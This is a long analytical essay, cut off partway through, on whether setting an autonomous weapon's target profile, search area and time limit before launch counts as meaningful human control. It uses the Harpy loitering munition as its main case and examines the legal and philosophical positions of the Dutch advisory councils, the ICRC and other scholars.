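# Limiting where and how long an autonomous weapon may attack, as a form of human control

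## Weapons launched at a type of target instead of a chosen one

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. With most weapons in service, a pilot or gunner picks out a particular tank or building and then fires. With an autonomous weapon, a person decides what type of object the weapon may strike, where it may search and perhaps for how long, and the weapon selects the object and the moment. States have discussed such weapons in Geneva since May 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Some participants in the wider debate hold that limits on target type, area and time are themselves a form of human control, even though nobody looks at the individual target. The question is whether setting limits before launch can replace human judgment of each strike.

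The standard example is the Harpy, a loitering munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). It is an expendable armed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. IAI developed it in the 1980s to counter radar-guided anti-aircraft missiles, which had cost the United States more than 200 aircraft in Vietnam, according to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*. Air forces had responded with "Wild Weasel" flights, in which one crew exposed itself to a missile battery so that others could find and attack it. The Harpy does both jobs without putting a pilot at risk. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, quote a description of its intended targets as ones "that you know are there, but not exactly where".

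The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2014), in Washington, knew of no weapon in use other than the Harpy that loitered over a wide area, searched and attacked. Watts and Bode (2023) record in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* that Taiwan has since developed a look-alike, the Chien Hsiang, and planned to build 104 of them.

### A Harpy mission from programming to impact

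The fullest public account of a mission is The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), written with help from IAI. Bode and Watts rely on it for several steps of their own description, so the two accounts are not independent.

The crew makes its decisions on the ground, where it programs the Harpy with a "loitering area" and a database of the signals that known air-defence radars emit. The Harpy's seeker detects radar transmissions, and the stored signals make up the target profile, the set of sensor readings that triggers a strike. The crew does not enter or need to know the position of any radar. IAI advertises the Harpy as suitable for launch "without prior intelligence on the target's location".

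A rocket pushes the Harpy out of a canister, usually on a truck. The wings unfold and a piston engine with a rear propeller takes over. The aircraft can reach a speed of 225 knots (about 415 kilometres an hour) and an altitude of 15,000 feet. It flies itself to the loitering area using a programmed route or satellite coordinates.

Activation is the moment after which the weapon needs no further human act to strike. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) build on the same idea in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, where they define an autonomous system as a machine that performs some task on its own "once activated" and call the human "out of the loop" when nobody can intervene any more. A Harpy in its autonomous mode is in practice activated at launch, and it may strike hours later.

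The Harpy circles over the area and compares the signals it receives with its database. When a signal matches, the Harpy dives at the source, vertically if necessary, because most air-defence systems have a blind spot directly overhead. The warhead weighs 15 kilograms, according to Defense Update's *IAI Introduces New Loitering Weapons for Anti-Radiation, Precision strike* (2016). If the radar's crew switches it off before impact, the seeker loses the signal, and the Harpy can break off the dive and return to circling. The Aviationist describes this as an automatic abort, but no person takes part in it. For human control, the relevant kind of abort is a human command that stops an attack after launch.

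Watts and Bode report that a crew can program the newer version, the Harpy NG (for "New Generation"), to attack a secondary target or ditch in a designated area if no radar transmits. They do not specify what a secondary target may be, but if it is a set of fixed coordinates, the mission ends as an ordinary attack on a chosen target. The aircraft does not come back, because IAI left out landing gear and parachutes to save cost and weight. Someone therefore has to decide before launch where the weapon will come down if it finds no radar to attack.

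### Range, endurance and seeker

IAI no longer publishes figures for the Harpy's range or loitering time, and promises only "longer range and extended loitering capability" in its current brochure, *HARPY* (2025). Watts and Bode took their figures of 200 kilometres and nine hours from the company's website as of early 2023.

Palladyne AI's *HARPY*, a seller's page for the same weapon, also gives missions of up to nine hours. When IAI introduced the Harpy NG in 2016, it said it had put a new radar seeker into the airframe of a sister weapon, the Harop. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) gives that aircraft nine hours too. But Defense Update reported "about six hours" for the Harpy NG when it was introduced. All of these numbers come from the maker, a seller or the trade press, and no official test result is public. A fair estimate is six to nine hours, with nine better supported.

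The 200-kilometre figure is more doubtful, and the doubt matters more. The catalogue lists it as the Harpy's range, but Bode and Watts call it a communication range in their report, which must be nearer the truth. At top speed the Harpy covers 200 kilometres in about half an hour, so if that were its full range, most of its nine hours of fuel would be useful only for circling. Brookings gives even the original Harpy, which could stay in the air for 2.5 hours, a travel distance of more than 300 miles (about 480 kilometres). Because the Harpy needs no communication to strike, a communication range doesn't limit where it can attack, and it can probably hit targets far beyond 200 kilometres.

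IAI says the Harpy NG's seeker covers "much lower frequencies" than its predecessor's because newer air-defence radars had moved down the spectrum, but the exact bands are not public. A receiver that covers more of the spectrum also picks up more kinds of transmitter, so more of the sorting depends on the signature database.

Public sources do not establish whether anyone has used the Harpy in its autonomous mode, or how often. Bode and Watts could not verify when operators run it autonomously and when manually, and they cite the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) for the same uncertainty. Manual use is at least possible, because IAI developed a data link in the early 2000s that lets an operator designate targets remotely. The 2025 brochure claims "unmatched mission success in combat" but does not specify the war or the mode. China, India, South Korea and Turkey have bought the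 weapon, but the published accounts do not describe how their forces operate it.

### HARM, Harpy and Harop

Long before the Harpy, aircraft carried anti-radiation missiles that home in on radar signals, such as the American HARM. Brookings, drawing on a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, classes the HARM as a semi-autonomous homing missile because a person directs it at a target and it then has only a short flight in which to find it. That flight lasts about 4.5 minutes and covers some 55 miles. The original Harpy's 2.5 hours are 33 times as long, and nine hours would be 120 times as long. These are a journalist's round figures, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

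The difference in time follows from what the person launching the weapon knows. Someone who fires a HARM knows of a particular radar and has decided to destroy it. Launching a Harpy is a decision to destroy any radars of certain types that transmit within an area over the following hours, without knowing how many there will be, if any.

The Harop shares the Harpy's airframe and canister but has a daylight and infrared camera in place of the radar seeker, and a two-way data link to an operator. Like the Harpy, it can be launched with no known target. Naval News' *Loitering Munitions*, a text that IAI sponsored, describes the concept as "shoot first and then seek a target". But a person sees the target on video before the attack, orders the dive and can abort it. Bode and Watts identify four points at which a Harop operator can exercise control: choosing the area, redirecting the aircraft on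 its way, inspecting the target before authorising the attack, and calling the attack off. In autonomous mode, a Harpy crew can choose only the area and the target profile.

| | HARM | Harpy (autonomous mode) | Harop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person has settled at launch | A particular radar | Types of radar and a search area | A search area |
| Who or what picks the object | The person firing | The weapon, by matching radar signals | The operator, from live video |
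| Longest time from launch to strike | About 4.5 minutes | 2.5 hours (original); six to nine hours (current) | Nine hours |
| Human judgment after launch | None | None | Before and during the attack |

A weapon can be launched without a known target and still need a human decision to strike, as the Harop does. The HARM gets no human judgment after launch, but few people object to that because a person judged the target radar a few minutes earlier. The Harpy differs from both because it is launched without a known target and strikes without a human decision.

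Some weapons can strike with or without a human judging the target, depending on the mode chosen. IAI sells a smaller relative, the Mini Harpy, that has both kinds of seeker and offers "fully autonomous operation as an option" as well as operator control.

### What counts as a limit

Before launch, a person limits what type of target the weapon may attack, where and for how long, and sometimes how many strikes it may make. Each of these limits needs to be stated more exactly than it usually is.

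A commander may intend to attack only "the enemy's air-defence radars", but the weapon identifies them by a target profile, which is a list of signal characteristics. Anything that transmits a matching signal fits the profile, whether or not the commander had it in mind. Intention and profile can also differ when a weapon uses other sensors. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz describes a munition that flies to an area, switches on its seeker and runs an image classifier until it finds a Russian tank. Its target profile is whatever the classifier labels as a Russian tank.

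The area limit sets the boundary within which the weapon may search and strike, and the time limit sets how long after activation it may do so. A cap on strikes limits how many may follow from one human decision. A single Harpy can strike only once because it destroys itself, but Military Periscope's *Harpy lethal UAV* describes a system that operates several aircraft at once to cover a target area. In that case, the cap is the number of aircraft the crew launches.

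A limit on where and how long an autonomous weapon may attack can be a candidate for human control only if someone sets it deliberately, rather than leaving it to the weapon's fuel or range. The anti-personnel and anti-armour munitions in Watts and Bode's catalogue can stay up for between 15 minutes and six hours and reach between 5 and 50 kilometres. A radius of 50 kilometres encloses about 7,850 square kilometres. If a commander launches such a weapon and lets only its fuel limit it, the boundary reflects an engineer's choice of tank, not anyone's view of what is on the ground that day. A commander who knows the terrain and confines the same weapon to a radius of 5 kilometres has made a decision about some 79 square kilometres, a hundredth of the area.

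Writers on the subject do not always distinguish limits built into a weapon from limits set for a particular attack. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes a 2019 article by Shelby Smith which suggests that loitering munitions may offer a model for control without human monitoring, because they have "specific limits to their range". But nobody sets that range for the particular attack. Published accounts of the Harpy document two limits that a crew does set, the signature database and the loitering area. They also give its endurance and describe what the Harpy NG can do if it finds no target, but IAI mentions no setting that would let a crew end the search after, say, one hour of a possible nine.

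### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Judging a strike means, at a minimum, applying three rules of the law of armed conflict to it.

The principle of distinction permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives, not on civilians or civilian objects. An air-defence radar is an easy case because it is a military objective by nature, not only through its present use or location. A bridge is harder because it may be a military objective this week but not next week.

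Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Whether an attack on a radar is proportionate depends on who is nearby and how much military advantage destroying it would bring at that point in the fighting, and a receiver for radar signals detects neither. The judgment can therefore differ between two identical radars, or for the same radar between morning and evening.

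Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out precautions, which are the duties to do what is feasible to verify targets, to reduce civilian harm and to call off attacks that turn out to be unlawful. The duty to call off an attack can be met only if a person or a system can still detect that the attack has become unlawful.

The Harpy is in one respect a favourable test of the claim that limits are enough, because its target type raises so little doubt under the rule of distinction. Bode and Watts apply the same reasoning to armoured vehicles, which civilians seldom drive, but reject it for human beings, whose status can change. Of the 24 loitering munitions they examined, 14 have target profiles for people and 18 are advertised for use in towns and cities, although manufacturers say that an operator approves each strike by most loitering munitions.

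Lawyers disagree about who must apply the rules. The ICRC, as quoted by Jensen, holds that they call for "context-specific judgements" by the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, meaning that a person must assess whether a particular strike is lawful and right given the facts at that place and time. Jensen replies that the rules on precautions require an analysis but don't require a human to perform it, and that machines may one day perform it as well as humans or better. He adds that the states in the CCW have never acknowledged a duty to involve a human in selecting and engaging targets. Those who defend the limits as a form of control don't have to accept Jensen's view. They can agree that a person must judge, and say that the person does so at launch, before the weapon has found a target.

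## The argument that setting the limits is enough control

Most defenders of the limits state only part of the argument they need to show that judgment at launch is enough. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. A person can judge a class of possible strikes in advance, without seeing any of them.
2. Narrow limits make that class small enough for the person to foresee what the strikes could do.
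3. The facts the person relied on at launch still hold when the weapon strikes.
4. The weapon stays inside its limits.

If all four hold, a person has already judged every strike the weapon makes. It should not matter, then, that the judgment came two hours before the strike, or that nobody knew at the time which radar the weapon would hit.

Suppose a commander could confine a Harpy to ten square kilometres of uninhabited desert for one hour and load it with the signals of two types of air-defence radar. The commander cannot predict which radar it will hit. According to the argument, the commander only has to consider the worst strike the limits allow, the one with the most civilian harm for the least military gain, and conclude that even this one would be lawful and worth making. That strike might hit a radar of little importance while a civilian driver is delivering fuel to it. If that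 strike would be acceptable, so would every other strike inside the limits.

If nobody can judge a class of strikes in advance, narrowing the limits does not help. Even if the area is one hectare and the time five minutes, the commander has permitted the strikes without judging any of them. If judging in advance is possible but the limits are too wide, the commander did not know what strikes might follow. If the facts change after launch, for example because the enemy has towed the radar into a village, the commander made a real judgment, but about a situation that no longer exists. If the weapon leaves its limits, the strike falls outside the class that the commander judged.

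If the weapon hits a civilian transmitter that matches the target profile, it has still operated within its limits, and the fault is the commander's for not foreseeing this.

### The Dutch councils and the "wider loop"

In April 2015 the Dutch government asked two advisory bodies, the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and a committee on public international law, for advice on autonomous weapons. Their joint response, AIV's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), set out the argument in an official report.

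Writers on autonomous weapons often speak of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, meaning the cycle of selecting a target and attacking it. The two councils call this the narrow loop and place it within a wider loop, in which armed forces set objectives, develop and rank targets, choose a weapon, plan the mission and assess the result. Their main example is the Harpy. People are out of the narrow loop once the Harpy is activated, but they have already decided to launch it and restricted its target type, time and area. These restrictions are "the result of human decisions", the councils write, and "in reality, the weapon does not make any decisions". In their view, the decision to use force has merely moved "to an earlier stage". They see no gap in accountability, because the commander who decides to deploy the weapon is responsible, and possibly also the soldier who activates it.

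The councils attached strict conditions to this. The commander must know how likely the weapon is to misread a signal, whether its target profile leaves room for false targets, and whether civilians are in the area. Activation is the last moment at which anyone can apply the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, so the interval before the strike calls for "greater restraint", and a commander cannot claim afterwards that the result was unforeseeable. The councils would permit such weapons only where it is almost certain that no violation will follow, and they expected that few situations would qualify. They claim that limits can be enough in some places, and that human control is "more pronounced" the shorter the mission and the less the weapon can move about.

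Christof Heyns, a prominent opponent of autonomous weapons, had called for a moratorium on them in 2013, when he was the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. AIV reports that he nevertheless discussed the view that whoever programs a weapon for a defined area and a limited time has already assessed military necessity and proportionality, and that he found it a potentially useful interpretation of "meaningful human control". The British organisation Article 36 brought that phrase into the debate, and it has become the usual name for the degree of control people ought to keep.

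The councils' follow-up, AIV's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), drops the loop vocabulary because it had not helped the international talks. It urges the government to seek a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons and to regulate "semi-autonomous" ones. It adopts a five-level scale to describe the difference, from level one, where a human selects every target, to level five, where the weapon selects and attacks targets "on the basis of the mission goals as defined at the planning/activation stage", with no further human involvement. The councils hold that level five leaves no human control and is incompatible with the law.

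A Harpy in its autonomous mode fits the description of level five, yet the same report, following an article on French policy, lists the Harpy as semi-autonomous. Placing it at level five would mean that the councils had abandoned their 2015 argument that choosing the limits before launch counts as meaningful control. But elsewhere in the report they accept "far-reaching autonomy" on condition that the duration and the area are limited. The councils therefore seem to have kept the argument while adopting a scale that, read literally, excludes it.

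### Decisions stored in software and in directives

Tim McFarland makes a more sweeping claim in a post on the ICRC's blog, under the heading "Autonomous control is human control". He argues that people write the software that runs an autonomous weapon, and that the software determines how the weapon behaves unless it malfunctions, so the control system is "itself the means of exercising human control". In his view, an attacker who uses such a weapon has chosen a human decision that was specified earlier and is carried out by a machine over one that a person makes during the attack. The operator's decision may become broader and "more policy-like", but it is still a human decision to attack.

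The argument is right that the weapon's behaviour comes from people, which helps correct loose talk of machines deciding to kill. But by the same reasoning, a landmine would be under enough human control because people design its trigger, and so would an autonomous weapon launched with no limits on area or time. The people involved also know different things, and the argument doesn't account for this. A programmer who knows how the weapon matches signals has never heard of the valley it will search, and the commander may know that valley well without any idea of how the software works.

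McFarland avoids the worst of this by treating control as meaningful only if the human and technical measures together keep the operation within the commander's intent and the law. On this view, armed forces should use autonomy only as far as they can show that the operation stays within both, which may or may not require a person in the loop. But with this condition added, the claim again depends on what the commander could foresee and on whether the facts stay the same.

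Jensen quotes *Automated Defense Technology* (Smith, 2019), an introductory article by a law student, on the Harpy's limits. In that passage, Smith credits such limits only with "an element of control", which may not be enough, and does not test whether they would satisfy the law.

Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) gives the most developed account of how someone might judge strikes in advance. She starts from the advance care directive, a document in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide for themselves. The directive is valid once the patient signs it, governs what other people do later, and can result in death. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems that will act when no human can usefully intervene.

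The directive would follow a long preparation in which commanders worked with the system in development, exercises and simulation. The simulation would slow events down for a system that acts faster than people can think, so that commanders could work through each decision, and speed them up for one that does almost nothing for hours, much like a loitering munition. Devitt draws on research into boredom to argue that watching in real time may be a poor form of control, because a person who watches an uneventful search for six hours loses attention. Commanders who deliberate carefully beforehand, with experts at hand, could make a better judgment than a tired operator would in the final seconds. This possible advantage of early judgment is the best positive reason for accepting that people can judge strikes in advance.

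Devitt acknowledges that her precedent is weak. Medical directives emerged in the 1970s, and she cites "a wealth of evidence" that they fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients and doctors find it very hard to discuss in enough depth how an illness might progress, and decisions near the end of life change quickly with the patient's condition. She writes that anyone planning to use autonomous systems in confusing surroundings should take this seriously. But she argues that a machine, unlike a patient, can be restricted to a few functions and will not change its mind.

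A further difference weakens the analogy. Relatives and doctors interpret a medical directive in light of what has happened since the patient signed it, and even then it often fails. No one interprets a Harpy's settings after launch. The medical case therefore shows only that people accept advance instructions when someone is present to apply them, which is not enough to support the argument for limits.

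### A pilot who never sees the target

Much ordinary bombing involves no new judgment at the moment of release either. In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, whose research drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, describes a routine mission. An F-16 pilot attacks a military compound with JDAMs, bombs that use satellite guidance to steer themselves to given coordinates. Before take-off the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, a recommendation on weapons, the aim points and a weather forecast, which predicts cloud and heavy rain.

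A pilot is about to bomb a compound that intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved as a target. The pilot will not see it. The pilot loads the coordinates and flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound, where a computer suggests the best moment for release. The pilot then presses the switch, and the bombs guide themselves to the target. The pilot does not gather intelligence on the target or carry out a legal analysis, and often does not need to ask for approval in flight when the risk of civilian harm is low.

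Ekelhof argues that control is "distributed" over many people at different stages. She concludes that one should ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions, and that asking whether this pilot exercises meaningful control is probably the wrong question. Her view resembles the councils' wider loop, but the two are not fully independent, because she attended the Dutch committee's meetings in 2015 as an observer.

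Her case shows that a lawful attack doesn't always involve a person looking at the target and deciding to fire. It is weaker support for autonomous weapons, because the staff who approved the compound judged one object at one place and estimated the civilian harm there, while the Harpy's crew has no particular radar to approve and no surroundings to assess. The F-16 mission supports letting some people judge an attack and others release the weapon later, but it isn't an example of anyone judging a whole class of strikes.

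It does not refute the main rival standard either. Article 36's *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015) calls for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". According to Ekelhof, the organisation denies that pressing a button on a computer's cue, without understanding, amounts to control. The pilot in the rain comes close to doing that, but other people had considered the individual attack. Whether anyone has considered a Harpy's attack depends on what counts as the attack. The commander has considered the launch, but nobody has considered the weapon's dive at a particular radar. Roff and Moyes (2021) identify a similar ambiguity in the idea of meaningful control, which can apply to the technology itself or to the wider situation in which someone uses it.

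### Artillery and cruise missiles

The oldest defence of limits is that armies have always fired at places nobody was watching. AIV takes this argument from a 2015 CNAS working paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, and uses it against the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of academics. ICRAC had demanded that a commander have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a means of quickly aborting the attack. AIV replies that people have fought without perfect awareness since the invention of the catapult, and that only modern weapons can change course or abort in flight.

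The reply works against a demand that strict, because a standard that every howitzer fails cannot describe the control people already have over weapons. But the duty to take precautions covers what is feasible, and more is feasible now than when armies used catapults. The Harop gives its operator live video and a way to abort the attack. An army that could use a Harop cannot defend using a Harpy merely by pointing out that catapult crews had neither.

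A Harpy differs from a shell or a cruise missile more clearly in who chooses the place it strikes than in how long it takes to strike. A gunner or a mission planner chooses a point and can find out what is around it. A Harpy's commander chooses an area, and the radar's crew decides where within it the warhead will land, because the weapon goes wherever they have parked. A shell lands within a minute or two, but a subsonic cruise missile needs about an hour to fly 1,000 kilometres, and civilians can reach the target in that time too. A Harpy confined to one hour would leave no larger gap between decision and strike than that missile does.

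A commander who sets a search area must know about far more ground than one who fires at fixed coordinates. If a strike can hurt civilians within 100 metres, a figure used here only for illustration, the commander who fires at fixed coordinates has to know about one circle of that radius. A search area with a radius of 5 kilometres covers 2,500 times as much ground, since (5,000 ÷ 100)² = 2,500. Terrain brings the figure down, because a radar truck cannot park on a cliff or in a lake. Nearly all of the extra ground matters around a town, though in open desert it may contain nothing the commander needs to know about.

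A defender might answer that artillery also fires at areas, and that a gunner who shells a wood accepts harm to anything in it. But as AIV notes, the law forbids attackers to treat an area as a single target if it contains only a few scattered military targets among a concentration of civilians. One advantage of the Harpy over shells and cruise missiles is that it strikes only if something is transmitting. A cruise missile aimed at a compound will hit it even if the enemy has left and other people have moved in.

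Britain's Brimstone missile lies between these cases. In one mode, the crew designates a box on the ground, and the missile searches it for armoured vehicles and attacks what it finds. The missile cannot loiter and is wasted if it finds no target, so the crew must have good reason to believe that there are targets in the box. But the Royal Air Force found this mode incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 it urgently requested a laser-guided version that would let a person select the target. A military user thus rejected limits far tighter than the Harpy's as insufficient in a war fought among civilians, though one air force's rules for one campaign do not settle the general question.

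### Objections to the wider loop

Amoroso and Tamburrini, two members of ICRAC, make the most direct criticism in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a 2019 report. They call the Dutch approach overly permissive. It may work for deliberate targeting, in which planners know that a military objective exists and where it is, but it helps little with targets that turn up during the mission, the only kind the Harpy was built to find. In a populated area, they argue, the approach "drives a wedge" between a state's duty of care towards civilians and its ability to meet that duty through its own people. Loitering makes this worse, because the conditions that justified activation may change while the weapon circles.

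They also quote the ICRC's 2019 statement that control in the wider loop does "not adequately capture the requirement for human control under IHL" (international humanitarian law, or the law of armed conflict). The posts by McFarland and Ekelhof on the ICRC's blog are therefore not its policy.

Amoroso and Tamburrini overstate part of their criticism when they write that the Dutch approach gives the weapon "humanly unrestrained autonomy after deployment", because a boundary set by a person does restrain the weapon. But after launch, no person can respond to a change. The point about the wedge is stronger because it applies even if the commander did everything right. A state can foresee the strikes, judge them carefully and build a weapon that never leaves its area, and still be unable to act on what it learns ten minutes after launch. The objection is to the premise that the facts still hold,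 so it has little force where nothing relevant can change in the time allowed.

The two critics make that allowance only within narrow bounds. They want people to select the targets by default, and would let states agree on exceptions according to the mission, the place and the weapon's capabilities. They accept a human with only a veto for systems that shoot down incoming rockets. Their 2019 report treats level five as incompatible with meaningful control. They have since allowed one exception, for an area and a time so tightly confined that the targeting decisions can reliably be traced to human operators. (The Dutch councils took their five-level scale from these same critics, which may explain why it fits their own argument so badly.)

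The exception is sound, because if the area and time were shrunk until only one known tank could fit the limits, setting them would amount to choosing that tank. Setting limits stops being a way of choosing targets somewhere between that case and a nine-hour search over hundreds of square kilometres, but neither side has identified where. AIV cites Article 36's view that control decreases as a weapon operates for longer, over a wider area and with a broader target profile, and where more people and objects could match that profile. For instance, a weapon that recognises vehicles by heat and shape might attack a school bus.

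Bode and Watts call control through such limits nominal. That is a fair description when a commander launches a loitering munition and lets it search until its fuel runs out. It is less fair when the commander has studied the area, excluded the villages and chosen the time, because those limits affect who can be killed.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also make an objection that does not depend on changing facts. They argue that respect for human dignity, even that of enemy combatants, requires a moral agent to make the decisions that affect people's lives. Whoever launches a Harpy makes no decision about the particular crew of the radar it attacks. If the objection holds, nobody can properly judge a class of strikes in advance, however narrow the limits. But it would also rule out much that armies do without controversy, such as shelling a trench without considering the individuals in it. Its supporters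 need to explain why choosing a place to attack respects those individuals when choosing a type of target does not.

### Whether a fixed limit can respond to reasons

In 2018, the Delft philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published an influential account of meaningful human control. They adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, on which people control an action if the process that produces it would respond to reasons for acting differently. Their account sets two conditions for autonomous systems. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under "tracing", the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands its capabilities and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

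Limits can satisfy the tracing condition fairly easily, because a trained commander who chose the area, understood the seeker and signed the order is the sort of person it requires. The tracking condition is harder to satisfy, because a fixed limit does not change with circumstances. Once the Harpy is in the air, its behaviour depends on whether a matching radar is transmitting. This corresponds to one human reason, the wish to destroy air defences. However, a family beside the radar would be a reason not to attack, and their presence would not change what the weapon does.

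The defender can answer that the limit already reflects the relevant reasons. The commander drew the boundary to exclude a village, and would have drawn it elsewhere if the village had been elsewhere. So at launch, the system as a whole responds to where civilians are. That system includes more than the aircraft, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply their conditions to people, devices and institutions together. Soldiers who keep civilians out of the area would therefore help to meet the tracking condition, even though the weapon has no information about them.

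This answer works only for facts that cannot change during the mission or that somebody keeps from changing. If the family arrives after launch, the commander has a reason to stop the attack, but nothing in the system responds to that reason. So a fixed limit can meet the tracking condition only if the facts the commander relied on at launch are certain to last until the strike.

Another philosopher, Johannes Himmelreich, has a more lenient account. On his view, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not occur without that order. The second condition is easy to meet, because a Harpy strikes nothing unless someone launches it. To meet the first, the order to launch would have to produce only acceptable strikes in every relevantly similar situation, including those in which somebody drives up to the radar. That is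 implausible when the limits are wide. But Himmelreich allows that a commander may control a probability. A commander who knows and accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance that a civilian is near the radar would then control the risk, even if a civilian turns out to be there.

The two accounts therefore disagree about rare bad cases. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would call a system defective if it would ignore a civilian's arrival, even if no civilian ever arrives, while Himmelreich considers a small, known risk compatible with control. The law of armed conflict gives some support to each view. Proportionality concerns the harm an attacker expects, which suits judging the risk at launch. But the duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful can be met only if someone, or something, can still respond.

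## What must be judged at launch for every possible strike

Setting the limits counts as judging the strikes only if a person can judge a whole class of strikes before any of them happens. Distinction, proportionality and most of the precautions apply to each "attack", which Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The definition does not settle whether a launch that leads to several strikes is one attack or several. It also does not settle whether the attack begins when a person activates the weapon or when the weapon finds a target.

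### One attack or several

Suppose a commander sends eight Harpies into the same area with the same signature database. If the launch is a single attack, the commander can weigh the total civilian harm against the total military gain, and the gain from the other strikes may outweigh the harm from one very bad strike. If each strike is an attack, each of the eight must be lawful by itself. A lone Harpy can strike only once, so the number of attacks is not in dispute, but it still matters when the attack starts.

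The legal scholar Jonathan Kwik has compared several ways of counting attacks. The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests*, which summarises his work, gives an example in which the same events amount to 13 attacks if each shot counts and eight if each target counts. One could also count each burst of fire at a small group as an attack, or treat all shots at targets with a shared characteristic as one. Counting each activation as one attack would allow a weapon to do a great deal on its own, while counting each shot might leave no lawful use for autonomous weapons at all. Kwik prefers a middle course, treating strikes as one attack if they are close enough in time and space. Two Harpies that hit neighbouring radars within a minute would probably count as one attack, but two that strike five hours and 20 kilometres apart would not.

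Article 36 (2016) argues that the unit of legal judgment, the "attack", should be kept small. Richard Moyes accepts that one attack may involve several strikes on several objects, but he thinks it needs boundaries in space, time or concept. Without them, people would judge only large operations and stop judging local actions. A general might then approve a whole campaign for its expected results, even though many of its strikes would be unlawful if judged individually. Moyes fears that autonomous weapons will encourage this. As weapons search wider areas for longer, lawyers may stretch the word "attack" to cover whatever one launch can do. He doubts that national legal reviews of new weapons would help, because the weapon under review would already have loosened the test reviewers apply.

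In a 2019 paper on target profiles, Article 36 turns this into two practical demands. A weapon should not move from one attack to the next without a distinct human decision, and nobody should merge separate military objectives into one. These are arguments about how the law should develop as much as about what it already requires. Moyes concedes that existing law does not straightforwardly impose a very narrow limit.

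Scholars disagree just as much about when an attack starts. Sari (2026) collects several views in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute list three possible starting points: when the weapon is activated, when it identifies something as a potential target, and when it selects that target for a strike. The scholar Diego Mauri holds that the weapon attacks only when it releases force against a selected target. If Mauri is right, a Harpy that circles for six hours before striking begins its attack six hours after the commander's judgment at launch.

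### The ICRC's answer

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, treats each selection and strike of a particular person or object as a separate attack, even if the weapon fires several times at once. It also holds that each of these attacks begins when the weapon is activated. The eight Harpies could therefore carry out eight attacks, all beginning at launch.

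Counting each strike as a separate attack would rule out autonomous weapons if a person had to judge each strike as it happened, but the ICRC lets the commander make all the judgments together in advance. It reasons that only people can assess whether an attack is lawful, and that with an autonomous weapon they can do so only before activation. As a precedent, it cites the CCW's amended protocol on mines, under which several rules that usually govern attacks apply as soon as soldiers lay a mine, rather than when it explodes.

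Neither reason proves that a judgment at launch is good enough. The first shows only that there is no later opportunity to judge, which an opponent could treat as a reason to ban the weapon. The precedent could also support a ban, because most states later decided that restrictions on the use of anti-personnel mines had failed to protect civilians, and banned those mines altogether.

The target must be lawful when the weapon strikes, but the commander has to judge this at launch. The commander must therefore predict whether the target would be lawful in every strike that could happen anywhere in the area at any time while the weapon is active, "whoever or whatever may trigger" it. This prediction must allow for all relevant changes that are reasonably foreseeable. The ICRC considers this possible only if strict limits keep the number of potential outcomes small.

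The paper says that commanders must "ensure" that all possible strikes comply with the law, which nobody could do if the word is taken literally. Sari recounts that when states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, a draft required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified their targets correctly. The British delegation objected that this absolute obligation was unrealistic, and the conference settled on a duty to do "everything feasible". Since the ICRC also writes of a user being "reasonably satisfied", it probably means that the commander needs a well-founded expectation about each strike, not a guarantee. States disagree about how well founded that expectation must be. Norway's military manual permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty".

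A standard that seems safe for one strike can be less safe for many. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the eight Harpies has a 95 per cent chance of hitting an enemy radar rather than something else, and that the errors are independent. Each strike would easily meet Norway's standard. But the chance that all eight hit radars is 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent, which leaves about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrong strike. A commander who thinks only about a typical strike will miss this. Article 36 likewise argues that every additional use of force by a somewhat unpredictable weapon increases the risk of a serious mistake. This is a good argument for capping the number of strikes as well as the area and the time.

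### Sari's objection: nobody can verify a target that the weapon has not found

Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues that a commander cannot complete the legal assessment at launch. He starts from the duty in Article 57 to do everything feasible to verify that "the objectives to be attacked" are military ones. To meet it, he argues, the attacker must gather information, assess how reliable it is, decide the target's legal status, and confirm that the thing about to be struck is the one that was assessed. He calls the last step individuation.

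He argues that the duty applies to the particular object, not to its category. Someone can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object in front of a sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. Courts have taken a similar view. When the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried a commander for shelling the Old Town of Dubrovnik, it was not enough for the defence to suggest that enemy forces might have been somewhere inside the walls. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none.

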